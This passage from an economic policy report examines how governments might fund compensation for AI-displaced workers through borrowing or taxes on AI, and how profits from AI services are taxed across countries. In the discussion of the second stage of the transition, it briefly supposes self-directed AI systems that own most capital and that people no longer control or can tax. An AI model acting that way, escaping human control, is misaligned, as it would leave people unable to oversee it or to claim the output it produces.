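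Chow and colleagues compared forecasters' ten-year growth expectations with real interest rates, using inflation-linked bonds where they could. When expected growth rose by one point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates from 0.2 to 1. If that holds for AI, an extra point of growth would raise growth relative to real rates by half a point, which is worth about 0.6% of GDP a year to a state that owes 120% of GDP. These are correlations, and growth expectations explained at most a tenth of the changes in interest rates. Few of the forecasts could have involved growth as fast as some people expect from AI.

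Borrowing costs could rise years before tax revenue does. Suppose investors expect ordinary growth for five years, followed by five years in which growth is two points faster. Expected growth over the decade is then an average of one point higher, so by this estimate the ten-year real rate rises by about half a point immediately. For the first five years, when displaced workers need help, the government pays more on new long-term bonds and collects no extra tax. It could avoid the higher rate by borrowing for a year at a time, because one-year rates depend on growth over the next year, but it would then rely on the short-term debt that worries the IMF.

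The formula also has a term for uncertainty, which lowers interest rates because people save more as a precaution if they think AI might make them poorer. Workers who fear losing their jobs would also save more. A promise of generous compensation would give them less reason to save, so the programme itself might slightly raise the cost of borrowing.

Maresca (2025) reaches a more alarming result. In this model, people expect most of the income from powerful AI to go to those who are already wealthy when it arrives, so they compete to build up wealth beforehand. This pushes up interest rates well before any breakthrough. Blockworks, a financial newsletter, reports one-year rates of 10% to 16% in the model's main scenarios. Rates have not risen like this so far. A government that refinanced debt worth 36% of GDP at 10% instead of 4% would pay an extra 2.2% of GDP in interest in the first year,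 nearly as much as the compensation programme would cost.

### What bond markets have done so far

Many investors expect AI to push interest rates up. Reuters reports that Barclays and the Institute of International Finance, an association of banks, both argue that heavy AI investment will raise the neutral rate, the real interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. In *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (2026), the economic writer Matthew Klein finds support for this view in the American productivity boom that began in the mid-1990s, and concludes that real rates are too low now if AI delivers a similar boom.

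*Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd* (Ma, 2026) describes a fear that bonds sold by AI companies are drawing buyers away from US government bonds (Treasuries). MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this effect is large. Investors have begun to demand a higher return on many of these companies' bonds than on Treasuries, which makes the two less interchangeable. The Minneapolis Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, reports that spending on AI has so far barely changed total investment, and that private investment has stayed about the same share of American GDP since 2018.

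The most direct evidence comes from the days around major AI model releases. Estimates put the rise in the neutral interest rate in the United States since 2020 at about one percentage point. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, added up the rate's movements in the three-day periods around these releases, using four estimates based on bond prices. The rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in those periods, whereas it should have risen if optimism about AI had caused the increase. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

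An earlier study of 17 model releases also found that ten-year Treasury yields fell by an average of 0.066 percentage points over three days, according to Blockworks' *The AI bull case for bonds*. The study interprets the fall as a sign that investors expect slower growth. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig of Stanford with Kung and Paron, proposes a more optimistic explanation. A Treasury bond is a claim on future taxes, so if AI is likely to raise tax revenue, the bond becomes safer and investors accept a lower yield. KfW (2026), Germany's state development bank, summarises the research as showing that AI growth could make American debt more sustainable and lower the interest rate on it.

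The two explanations have opposite consequences for compensation. If Lustig is right, the United States can already borrow more cheaply because of expected growth. If investors instead expect slower growth, the government gets a lower rate for the same reason that it is less likely to have the revenue to repay the loan. Price movements alone cannot show which explanation is right. Christensen and Rudebusch's estimates also end in 2025, so they cannot explain the jump in yields in 2026.

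### If AI disappoints investors

A government that borrowed against an AI boom would also be exposed if the boom failed. The IMF measures such risks with debt-at-risk, the level that global government debt has only a 5% chance of exceeding three years ahead. In April it put debt-at-risk for 2028 at 117.2% of global GDP, compared with a central forecast of 98.8%.

In one scenario, investors lose faith in AI's productivity, investment in technology drops and American shares fall by 20%, about half as much as they fell after the dot-com boom. Debt-at-risk then rises by 2.4 points worldwide, with a rise of 3.5 points in advanced economies and 0.6 in emerging and developing economies. A long war in the Middle East would add 4 points worldwide.

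The IMF gives no matching figure for faster growth, and its chart of an "AI growth shock" shows the fall in share prices. It says that productivity gains that come sooner could improve debt dynamics "if real interest rates do not react much". It also estimates a 5% chance that global debt will be below about 85% of GDP in 2028, but this covers favorable developments of every kind and is not an estimate of AI's effect.

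If share prices crashed partway through a government's five-year loan, its revenue from taxes on share gains could fall and its borrowing costs could rise. Job losses might also slow, because firms would invest less. But companies that had already replaced staff with working software would have no reason to rehire them just because share prices had fallen.

### When interest rates are below growth

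The best-known case for being relaxed about government borrowing comes from Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF. In a 2019 lecture, *Public Debt and Low Interest Rates*, he argued that when the safe interest rate is below the growth rate, a government can borrow, pay the interest with more borrowing and never raise taxes to repay the debt. The first row of the table is an example, with the state's debt falling back below 120% of GDP about eight years after the programme ends. Blanchard also showed that this condition was normal in the United States, where growth had exceeded the interest rate on short-term government debt in every decade since the 1950s except the 1980s.

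Conditions have since become less favourable. After the 2008 financial crisis, government debt rose but interest rates fell, so interest costs stayed stable. The IMF describes that period as unusually easy. By April 2026, the global gap was only slightly below zero.

Interest rates could fall again, though. *What Next for r∗?* (Rachel, 2025) finds that the neutral rate in advanced economies fell by about five percentage points over half a century, partly because people save more when they expect longer retirements. The estimate for today is between 0% and 1.2%, mostly lower than markets expect, according to Brookings. Populations are still ageing, so the pressure towards low rates continues. Rachel names higher government debt and an AI productivity boom as the two things most likely to reverse that pressure.

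Blanchard's argument also depends on private investment earning low returns, because government borrowing uses savings that could have funded that investment. This condition matters more with AI. If AI data centres earn very high returns, society loses more from each one that government borrowing displaces. Borrowing 3% of GDP a year for compensation could then delay some of the growth needed to repay the debt. The effect would be smaller for a country that can attract foreign savings.

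### Japan

Japan's gross debt has been above 200% of GDP for most of the past fifteen years without a debt crisis. For much of that time, its government paid almost no interest on new ten-year bonds. The central bank bought about half of the government's bonds, domestic savers held most of the rest, and weak private demand for loans left plenty of money to lend to the government.

Japan's debt ratio is falling, and higher yields affect the budget slowly because most of the debt is in long-term bonds sold at low rates. The IMF estimates that Japan's primary balance in 2024–29 will be about 4% of GDP above the level that would keep the ratio stable. But ten-year yields reached 2% in December 2025 and thirty-year yields reached 3.4%, and both have stayed above those levels. The benefit of the low rates on existing debt will therefore shrink as old bonds fall due.

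Japan built up its debt when companies had little wish to invest, whereas an AI boom would make them want to invest heavily. Japan's experience is therefore most relevant if AI displaces many workers but adds little to output. Tax revenue would then be weak, but interest rates would probably be low too, so lower interest payments would offset some of the shortfall. In a strong boom, interest rates would be higher, but higher tax revenue would cover some of the extra interest.

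Higher interest rates spread across borders, but the growth from AI may stay in a few countries. The IMF finds that when the US government borrows more than investors expected and American yields rise by one percentage point, ten-year yields elsewhere rise by 0.8 to 0.9 points. If the US government borrowed to compensate American workers, Italy or Brazil would pay more interest on its own debt. A country that imported its AI could lose jobs and gain little growth, while a boom elsewhere raised its interest rates.

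### Central banks and the dollar

A central bank can hold down its government's borrowing costs by buying bonds, as many did after 2008 and during the pandemic. It pays for the bonds by creating reserves, which are deposits that commercial banks hold at the central bank. The state still pays interest on the debt, because most central banks pay the current short-term rate on reserves. When a central bank buys a ten-year bond, the state as a whole replaces a fixed-rate loan with one whose rate can change at any time.

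Central bank bond purchases work best when inflation is low. If AI lowered prices, as pessimists about revenue fear, a central bank would have a reason to buy bonds just when the government needed to borrow. Kevin Warsh, chair of the US Federal Reserve, calls AI "structurally disinflationary", according to Christensen and Rudebusch. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, expects AI to raise the neutral rate and has modestly increased his estimate of it. With inflation above target, large bond purchases would risk raising inflation further.

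Central banks are now reducing their holdings of government debt. Over about fifteen years, the Federal Reserve and foreign investors together took on some $11 trillion of additional American government debt. Since 2022, private American investors have bought almost $5 trillion, and hedge funds, which often buy with borrowed money, have become important in the market. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, recommends in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) that their support for bond markets stay "temporary, targeted and reversible". Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, warns that if the Federal Reserve buys enough bonds to keep yields low, Congress may see no sign that lenders are worried and put off correcting the deficit.

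The dollar gives the United States a further advantage. Banks, companies and foreign governments hold Treasuries as a safe, easily sold store of dollars, and for decades they accepted a lower yield for that convenience. This discount has shrunk as the Treasury has sold more bonds. By the IMF's measure, Treasuries recently paid more than the bonds of other rich countries after accounting for the cost of insuring against currency movements. Estimates vary by method, but several researchers find a larger decline in the discount than the IMF does.

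New buyers may replace some of the lost demand. A 2025 American law requires companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar, to back them with safe assets such as short-term Treasuries. Their purchases would help the United States finance a temporary programme, but with more short-term debt. No other indebted government could count on the same demand.

### Rogoff's doubts

Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard economist who was the IMF's chief economist before Blanchard, thinks governments would misuse the time that borrowing gave them. He made the case in an April 2026 Project Syndicate column, *Will AI Solve Rich Countries' Debt Woes?* Like the pessimists, he expects capital's share of income to rise and tax revenue to grow more slowly than output. He adds that capital is becoming harder to tax as wealth becomes more concentrated, mobile and politically powerful.

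Rogoff's stronger point is about politics. He argues that rich countries could have managed their budgets better long ago if their leaders had wanted to, and that "being rich has never been an obstacle to going bankrupt". If AI brought in more revenue, legislators might spend it. He also thinks AI will probably worsen deficits before it improves them, because he expects the costs to come first, including white-collar unemployment, protection against AI-assisted hacking and higher military spending.

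Rogoff offers no estimates, and the American budget surpluses of the late 1990s show that governments sometimes save part of a boom. But if events unfolded in the order he describes, a government would need the five-year loan. It would have to borrow during the worst years and then end the payments on time, even though the recipients would be voters.

Economists consulted for Reuters' *What AI windfall?* (2026) take a milder view. They think an AI boom could give governments more time to repair their finances, but most of the repair would have to come from other measures. A state that used the extra time only to borrow more would end up in the last column of the table. At a gap of +2, its debt ratio would rise by about three points a year even after compensation payments had ended.

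## How much taxes on AI would raise and who would pay them

A government that cannot borrow cheaply during the transition has to raise the money through taxes. Paying $30,000 a year to 32 million Americans would cost about 3% of GDP. Paying it to 3.4 million, the number out of work after ten years in Dynan and colleagues' harshest scenario, would cost about 0.3%. The narrow taxes on AI in the table, applied to the industry as it stood in late 2026, would not cover even the smaller amount.

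| Tax | What it applies to | Rate | Yield a year | Share of GDP | Payments of $30,000 it would fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity tax | Data centres' electricity | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $1.8 billion | 0.006% | 59,000 |
| Token tax | $131 billion of AI sales | 3% | $3.9 billion | 0.012% | 131,000 |
| Charge per token | 18 quadrillion tokens | 50 cents per million | $9 billion | 0.03% | 300,000 |
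| Windfall profits tax | $100 billion of excess profit | 25% | $25 billion | 0.08% | 830,000 |
| Compute tax | $650 billion of spending on data centres and equipment | 5% | $33 billion | 0.1% | 1.1 million |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion of shares | 5% payout | $350 billion | 1.1% | 11.7 million |
| Consumption tax | About half of what households buy | 5% | $400 billion | 1.25% | 13 million |

Leddy attributes the electricity figure to Andrea Salinas, and the figure for the fund comes from Sanders's office. The rest are rough calculations based on a $32 trillion American economy.

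### What a token tax would raise

Casar's tax would take at least 3% of AI revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), and OpenAI's was $50 billion a month later (Landymore, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 2026). At 3%, the tax would raise $3.9 billion a year from their combined $131 billion. Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI also sell AI, but even if they doubled the taxable revenue, the tax would raise only about $8 billion at that rate.

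Annualised revenue is recent sales scaled up to a full year, so it overstates what a fast-growing company sells in a calendar year. Anthropic had $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. The tax on that would have been $1 billion.

The tax base could grow quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the two companies' combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of the year and late August. Growth has since become uneven, and OpenAI's sales have barely moved since September. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports the same slowdown. At a 3% rate, AI sales would have to equal a third of GDP to bring in 1% of GDP. The bill's rates rise with unemployment, but no rate could raise 1% of GDP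 from today's sales, because 1% of GDP is nearly two and a half times those sales.

Some people would charge a fixed amount per token instead. The blogger ranbeer reports that AI companies were processing about 1.5 quadrillion tokens a month for business customers and developers in late 2025. He also reports that the investor Mark Cuban has suggested a charge of under 50 cents per million tokens. At 50 cents, that volume would raise $750 million a month, or $9 billion a year. Volumes have probably grown a lot since then.

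### Who would bear it

AI companies would send the money to the government, but they have no profits to pay it from. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and a 3% tax would have added $509 million to the loss. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in a single quarter. Investors might cover the tax in the short run, but after that the companies would have to raise prices. Because their American rivals would owe the same tax, they could do so without losing many customers to them.

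Many of those customers are businesses, so households would pay slightly more for insurance, software or legal advice, depending on how much AI went into each. The tax would therefore work like a consumption tax with uneven rates, and displaced workers would pay it too.

The 3% tax could also apply several times to the same work. Suppose a software company buys $100 of AI services, pays $3 in tax, and builds them into an AI product that it sells to a law firm. If the product also counts as an AI service, the 3% applies again to the whole price, including the first $3. A value-added tax avoids this because businesses reclaim the tax on their purchases.

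### Tokens, chips and meters

A fixed charge per token would be the same however much the token is worth, so it would fall most heavily on the cheapest models. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens would add 2% to the price of a model that costs $25 per million and 500% to the price of one that costs 10 cents. The charge would also become a larger share of the price as prices fall. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reports that prices fell about 200-fold a year for two years in a row. At that rate, a charge that starts at 5% of the price would be 1,000% of it a year later. The 200-fold figure probably describes the price of a fixed level of ability, and average prices have fallen less because customers keep moving to better models.

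A percentage tax like Casar's adjusts automatically as prices fall, so it raises more money only if usage grows faster than prices fall. Usage has done so thus far, since the two companies' sales more than quadrupled in 2026.

One specialist quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* doubts that anyone can identify a single token reliably enough to tax it. Casar has proposed measuring computing power as well as tokens to stop companies from manipulating the token count.

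A company can also avoid a token tax by running an open-weight model on its own machines. This is rarely worth the trouble at a 3% rate, but at 50% it saves money whenever running a model in-house costs less than one and a half times the supplier's untaxed price. Avoidance therefore limits how far a government could raise the rate. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, who favour taxing AI use at the point of sale, think governments could enforce such a tax with the systems proposed for tracking large collections of AI chips. Those systems might find a warehouse full of chips but would probably miss a few servers at a law firm.

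The main attraction of a compute tax is that large data centres are hard to hide. But the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling, which reduces what the tax collects. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of training compute have usually been too high.

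Total spending on computing has risen anyway, because companies use the savings to build better models and serve more customers. Anthropic has made $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, and expects $451.6 billion of that to come due by the end of 2030. A 5% tax on that spending, which averages a little over $100 billion a year, would raise more than $5 billion a year from one company. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend roughly $650 billion that year on buildings and equipment, mostly for AI, and the same rate would raise about $33 billion. A tax on investment would raise more than a token tax because the industry invests far more than it earns in sales, but it would also discourage investment the most.

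Utilities already meter electricity, but Faivre and Cen point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a meter cannot separate the electricity a data centre uses for AI from what it uses for other work, such as search. They report that Virginia's legislators have approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. A company can avoid a state tax by building in another state, so a national tax would be harder to avoid.

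### What existing taxes collect from the boom

The US Treasury reports its receipts by type of tax, not by industry, so its accounts don't show how much revenue the AI boom has produced. Tax rules mean that much of the gain has produced little revenue so far. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and owed no tax on the money because proceeds from selling new shares don't count as income. If its earlier investors all sold at that valuation and paid the top capital gains rate of 23.8%, the government would collect at most about $350 billion, or 1.1% of GDP, and only once. It will collect far less, because pension funds, endowments and most foreign investors are exempt and founders may never sell.

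Employees pay ordinary income tax when they receive shares as pay, so the government collects some revenue early. But the company deducts the same amount, which lowers its corporate tax if it becomes profitable.

Most AI profits are in chips and cloud computing. Nvidia alone made about $120 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026. Each $100 billion of profit brings in up to $21 billion at the 21% corporate rate, and a 25% windfall tax would add $25 billion. Yet federal corporate tax receipts fell about 15% in the 2025 financial year, during the AI boom, partly because a new law let firms deduct the full cost of equipment immediately.

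California collects more from the boom because it taxes gains on shares at the same rates as wages and many owners of AI shares live there. In November 2025 its Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature, linked unexpectedly strong income tax receipts to enthusiasm about AI. It still forecast a deficit of nearly $18 billion, because state rules on school funding and reserves absorbed almost all the extra money.

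Ordinary taxes could collect more if AI speeds up growth across the economy. The Yale estimate of up to $216 billion in extra federal revenue in 2030 is about 0.6% of GDP, more than fifty times what the token tax would raise at today's sales. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, told Bloomberg Government that taxes on income and consumption are adequate because AI only creates income and consumption in a new way. He also doubts that AI will displace workers too quickly for governments to manage.

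### Korinek and Lockwood on what to tax first

Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, economists at the University of Virginia, have worked out which taxes would do the least damage as AI takes over work, mainly in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026). Korinek disclosed an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and stated that the company had no input into the analysis. In March 2026 Korinek went on leave from the university to join an Anthropic research institute, according to Campus Technology's *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026).

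A normal return is the least that investors will accept to fund a project, and economic rent is anything the project earns above that. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and investors need $8 million a year to build it. If it earns $20 million a year, the other $12 million is rent. A government that takes half the rent leaves investors with $14 million, so they still build. If the data centre earns exactly $8 million, any tax on that return would lead them to put their money elsewhere.

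Rents can be hard to recognise, because high profits may be a reward for risk. If ten companies each spend $1 billion on AI, nine fail and one returns $11 billion, investors as a group have earned an ordinary 10%. A tax that takes half of the winner's $10 billion profit leaves them with $6 billion of the $10 billion they invested. Korinek and Lockwood therefore note that a tax on rents must treat losses the same way as gains, which governments find difficult. A windfall tax on this year's most profitable AI company would also tax gains without offsetting losses.

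Taxing the normal return also penalises people for waiting to spend. At 5% a year, $100 grows to $432 in 30 years. A 40% tax on each year's return reduces the rate to 3%, so the $100 grows to only $243. The tax takes 44% of what the saver could have spent after 30 years, and nothing from someone who spends the $100 immediately. A consumption tax at a constant rate takes the same share from both.

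### Why they would not tax compute

In *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood compare a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Steel went into railways, bridges and machines, so a tax on it would have made them more expensive and slowed the growth that governments hoped to tax. Computing plays a similar part now. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht says the tax would make drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection more expensive.

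The comparison rests on a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed that, under fairly general conditions, a government should tax what consumers buy but not the goods that firms use to make other goods. This is why Korinek and Lockwood would tax only the AI services that consumers buy.

A token tax on consumers alone does the least damage but has the smallest base, partly because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. If consumers accounted for a third of the two companies' $131 billion, which is a guess, a 5% tax would raise about $2 billion.

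Opponents of AI taxes make similar comparisons. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) likens a compute tax to taxing tractors during the agricultural revolution. A Tax Foundation commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that the early United States relied on tariffs and taxes on particular goods because officials could collect them at ports and distilleries. Governments moved to broader taxes on income and consumption once technology made it possible. Token taxes have the same appeal because governments could collect them from the handful of companies that sell most of the AI, but being easy to collect does not make them good taxes.

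### Why consumption comes first

Korinek and Lockwood call the first stage of the transition the "twilight of labour". Machines do a growing share of the work, but people still do most of the consuming, so a consumption tax keeps its base. In their model, a constant 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-time 20% tax on all existing wealth.

Korinek and Lockwood also prove that replacing a tax on capital income with a higher consumption tax, while keeping the reward for work the same, would leave everyone in the model at least as well off. The proof requires that people can borrow freely and that their ability to earn does not change over time. Displaced workers' earning power has just fallen sharply, and few banks would lend to them. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that people who cannot save would bear the higher consumption tax without benefiting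 from the end of the capital tax. The result is therefore least reliable for the workers whom compensation is meant to help.

A tax on consumption could raise large sums. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a tax on all consumption would need a rate of about 37.5% to replace every federal, state and local tax in the United States. Each percentage point would raise about 0.67% of GDP. Actual value-added taxes reach only about half of household spending, because governments exempt things like rent and health care. They also reduce the income that other taxes apply to, and official American estimates usually subtract about a quarter of the revenue to account for this. After both reductions, a 5% tax would still raise about $400 billion a year.

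Poorer households would pay a larger share of their income under a 5% consumption tax. A family that earns $40,000 and spends all of it, half on taxed goods, would pay $1,000, or 2.5% of its income. A family that earns $1 million and spends $300,000, also half on taxed goods, would pay $7,500, or 0.75%. Korinek and Lockwood would correct this with transfers, or by taxing each household's income minus its savings at rates that rise with spending.

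People can avoid a broad consumption tax by doing for themselves what they would otherwise buy. Someone who prepares a will with an AI model on a home computer, for example, pays no tax on legal advice. Korinek and Lockwood expect such avoidance to matter more as AI improves, and would respond with higher taxes on goods that people use alongside whatever the government cannot tax. By that logic, the computer might be taxed at a higher rate. If consumption taxes reach a practical limit, Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on the normal return to capital as a second choice.

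### When AI systems own the capital

In the second stage, self-directed AI systems produce most of the economy's output and use most of it themselves, for example to build more data centres. People consume so small a share that a tax on their spending raises too little. The same could happen if a few owners of AI were already so rich that they reinvested nearly everything.

Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing AI as a harvesting problem. Each year the government decides how much of the AI capital to take for people and how much to leave to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax rate depends only on how much people prefer income now to income later, a preference commonly estimated at about 4% a year.

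Suppose AI systems own $100 trillion of capital that grows by 20% a year. A government that takes 4% of the capital each year, after that growth, collects $4.8 trillion in the first year and about $20 trillion a year a decade later. If it takes half each year, it collects $60 trillion in the first year, but the capital shrinks by 40% a year and annual revenue falls below $0.4 trillion after ten years.

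The 4% rate depends on a convenient assumption about how willing people are to wait for larger gains. If they are half as willing, and capital still grows by 20%, the best rate is about 11%. At either rate, the tax would have to cover everything the systems accumulate, because a company that deducts all its investment can grow for decades without reporting a taxable profit.

### Objections to waiting

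Matthew Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, commented on a draft of the paper in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025). He agrees that governments will probably tax consumption more, but expects this to be fairly easy. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax, and modest rates would be enough if AI made everyone much richer.

Weinzierl is also more willing to tax capital. Most countries tax dividends, profits and capital gains even though standard theory advises against taxing normal returns, and Weinzierl thinks they do so because these taxes make the economic system seem legitimate. Voters would care more about legitimacy if the owners of AI became enormously rich. Weinzierl also asks why AI systems that people no longer controlled would let anyone tax them.

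Weinzierl worries most about the displaced workers themselves and thinks a universal basic income alone is unlikely to meet their needs. Weinzierl would spend consumption tax revenue on large negative tax rates, which top up earnings from work that people find meaningful but that pays poorly.

Others want to tax AI's capital now. djarid (2026) objects in *Why Brookings Gets AI Taxation Wrong* that Korinek and Lockwood protect AI capital from all taxation in the near term. That overstates their position, since they would tax rents heavily throughout. But a 5% consumption tax would collect at most $2.5 million from someone who owns $50 billion in AI shares and spends $50 million a year. Korinek and Lockwood would address such owners only in the second stage, which may already have begun for the richest people.

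Others want a tax because it would slow automation. Michel's *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, which opposes a compute tax, reports that the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson has called one "a sensible policy lever to consider" for that purpose. Korinek and Lockwood leave some room for this argument, citing work by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz which finds that taxing machines that replace workers can steer inventors towards tools that help workers. Such taxes no longer do this once most labour has lost its value.

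### Layoffs that cost other firms their customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives a reason to tax automation that does not depend on sympathy for workers. A firm that replaces staff keeps all the savings, but those workers then spend less, and other firms lose most of those sales.

Suppose a task costs $100 in wages, or $30 with AI, so automating it saves $70. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost pay from a new job or benefits, and workers spend half their income on what this industry sells. The industry therefore loses $35 of sales. If seven equal firms share the market, the firm that automates loses $5 of those sales and its rivals together lose the other $30.

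Each further task costs more to automate than the last. The firm continues until converting one more task costs $65, while the seven firms acting together would stop at $35. With very many firms, each would automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profits. All the firms earn less than if they acted together, but none can gain by automating less on its own.

A tax on profits does not help in this model, because a firm maximises its profit by making the same choices even if it keeps only 70% of it. A universal basic income does not help either, since everyone receives it whether or not the firm automates. Wage insurance and retraining help somewhat by replacing more of the lost income. Only a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that rivals lose, removes the problem completely. This tax would be $30 per task with seven firms and about $35 with very many. It would fall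 to zero if displaced workers eventually recovered all their pay, and become a subsidy if they moved to better-paid jobs.

The size of the effect is doubtful. Workers might spend half their income on everything the economy sells, but not on one industry's products. Across the whole economy, however, owners spend some of their extra profits and lend the rest to companies that invest it, and a central bank can lower interest rates if total spending drops. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas allow owners to spend more in an extension of the model and find that some excess automation remains. The argument is strongest in a slump, when few companies want to borrow the owners' savings.

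If the model's figures were right, the tax would raise far more than the other taxes on AI. At 35% of wages, it would raise $87,500 a year from a firm that replaced a lawyer on $250,000. But the government would lose about $82,000 in tax on the lawyer's pay, so only about $5,500 would be left for compensation, plus whatever it collected on the firm's extra profit. If firms automated a tenth of all work despite the tax, it would raise about 2% of GDP, and most of that would replace lost taxes on wages. Officials would also have to count the tasks machines had taken over, and would run into the same problems as with a layoff tax.

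## Whether profits can be taxed where the jobs are lost

Most of the companies that sell the strongest AI are American, but the jobs their software replaces can be anywhere. When a French firm replaces a clerk with American AI, part of the clerk's old wage stays in France as extra profit for the employer, and the rest goes abroad to the supplier. France taxes the employer's share like any other profit, but the supplier's share mostly goes untaxed there because tax treaties date from a time when a company needed premises in a country to do much business there.

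### A payment from France

Suppose a French retailer employs a clerk on average pay, who costs it €60,000 a year including the employer's social contributions. The state collects about €28,000 of that. An American supplier offers AI that does the same work. Running it costs the supplier €10,000 a year, but no rival has anything as good, so the supplier charges €50,000.

The retailer probably signs its contract with an Irish company, since Anthropic and OpenAI both serve European businesses through Irish subsidiaries. It owes 20% French VAT on the service but reclaims the same amount, so the state gains no VAT at this stage. If the retailer keeps its €10,000 cost saving as profit, it pays €2,500 of it in French corporate tax, at a rate of 25%.

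Under most tax treaties, France may tax the Irish company's trading profits only if the company has a permanent establishment in France. A permanent establishment is a fixed place of business, such as an office, or an agent who regularly concludes contracts for the company. Having customers in France is not enough. Many foreign software companies have a sales office in Paris, but the office usually earns its costs plus a few percent, and France taxes only that margin.

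The Irish company does not own the software either. It pays its American parent for the right to sell it. Because the two have the same owner, tax authorities require them to use the price that unrelated companies would agree on, called the arm's-length price. A reseller takes little risk, so this price usually leaves it a small profit margin. If the margin is €2,000, Ireland collects €300 at 15%. The remaining €38,000 of profit goes to the parent. The United States taxes profits that American companies earn abroad from software they own at home at about 14%, so it collects about €5,300, or nothing while the parent makes losses.

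| | Clerk | AI at €50,000 | AI at €10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France collects | €28,000 | €2,500 | €12,500 |
| Ireland collects | 0 | €300 | about 0 |
| United States collects | 0 | €5,300 | about 0 |
| French shortfall | | €25,500 | €15,500 |

In the last column, competition has pushed the price of AI down to its cost. The retailer saves €50,000, and France collects €12,500 in tax if the retailer keeps the saving as profit. A treaty that let France tax the supplier's whole €40,000 profit in the middle column would raise French revenue there to the same €12,500, less than half of what the clerk's job brought in. Better international rules could therefore recover only part of the loss, and they matter most when AI is expensive.

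Ieong and colleagues warn that governments lose their taxing rights entirely when AI profits go to companies with headquarters abroad. That is nearly true of the AI supplier's profit, but governments can still tax what local businesses save by using AI, which is the larger part of the gain whenever AI is cheap.

France collects more if the customer is an insurer or a bank. Most financial services are exempt from VAT, so these firms can't reclaim the VAT they pay on what they buy. At a price of €50,000 the VAT would be €10,000, as much as France could collect by taxing the supplier's whole profit. It would also wipe out the insurer's saving, so the supplier would have to lower its price to win the contract, in effect paying part of the tax. Because finance employs many of the office workers AI could replace, this VAT acts as an unintended tax on automation. The IMF wants governments to remove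 VAT of this kind because it raises costs along the supply chain. According to Lawder, the IMF estimates that letting firms reclaim all the VAT on their purchases and having fewer exemptions would bring an average gain in well-being worth 0.26% of GDP.

### A payment from India

An Indian company that buys the same service owes 18% goods and services tax, India's version of VAT, and can usually reclaim it. India can also charge withholding tax, which France rarely applies to software suppliers. The Indian customer keeps back part of the payment and hands it to the government. India's treaty with the United States allows up to 15% on royalties and fees for technical services, which would be $7,500 on a $50,000 contract.

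An AI subscription probably falls outside both categories. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that a customer who buys standard software is not paying a royalty, and the treaty covers technical services mainly when the supplier passes on its know-how. Indian law also makes a foreign company taxable if it has enough sales or users in India, even without an office there, but the treaty overrides this rule for American companies.

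The remaining option is to tax the supplier's Indian subsidiary, if it has one. Alvarez & Marsal's *A&M Tax Policy Quarterly Outlook* (2026) describes a dispute over Netflix India, which distributes the group's streaming service for a small, low-risk margin. Tax officials argued that its marketing, subscriber recruitment and local servers had made it an owner of valuable assets, so India could tax a share of the group's larger profits. They raised its taxable income by about $55 million, but a tax tribunal in Mumbai rejected the increase. An AI company with Indian sales staff and local servers would be in a similar position, so the ruling makes it harder for India to tax more than a routine margin.

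### How easily profits and patents move

The arm's-length price is hard to check for AI. An official can compare the price of a steel shipment with the prices of others, but companies do not sell their most advanced models to unrelated buyers, so these models have no market price. This leaves room for profit shifting, or booking profits in a low-tax country when the activity or customers are elsewhere.

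Large technology companies have already moved their intellectual property for tax reasons. Alphabet told investors that since the end of 2019 it has licensed intellectual property from the United States instead of Bermuda. Microsoft disclosed in 2023 that the Internal Revenue Service wanted $28.9 billion more in tax for 2004 to 2013, mainly because it disagreed with how the company had divided profits among its subsidiaries. Microsoft disputed the claim.

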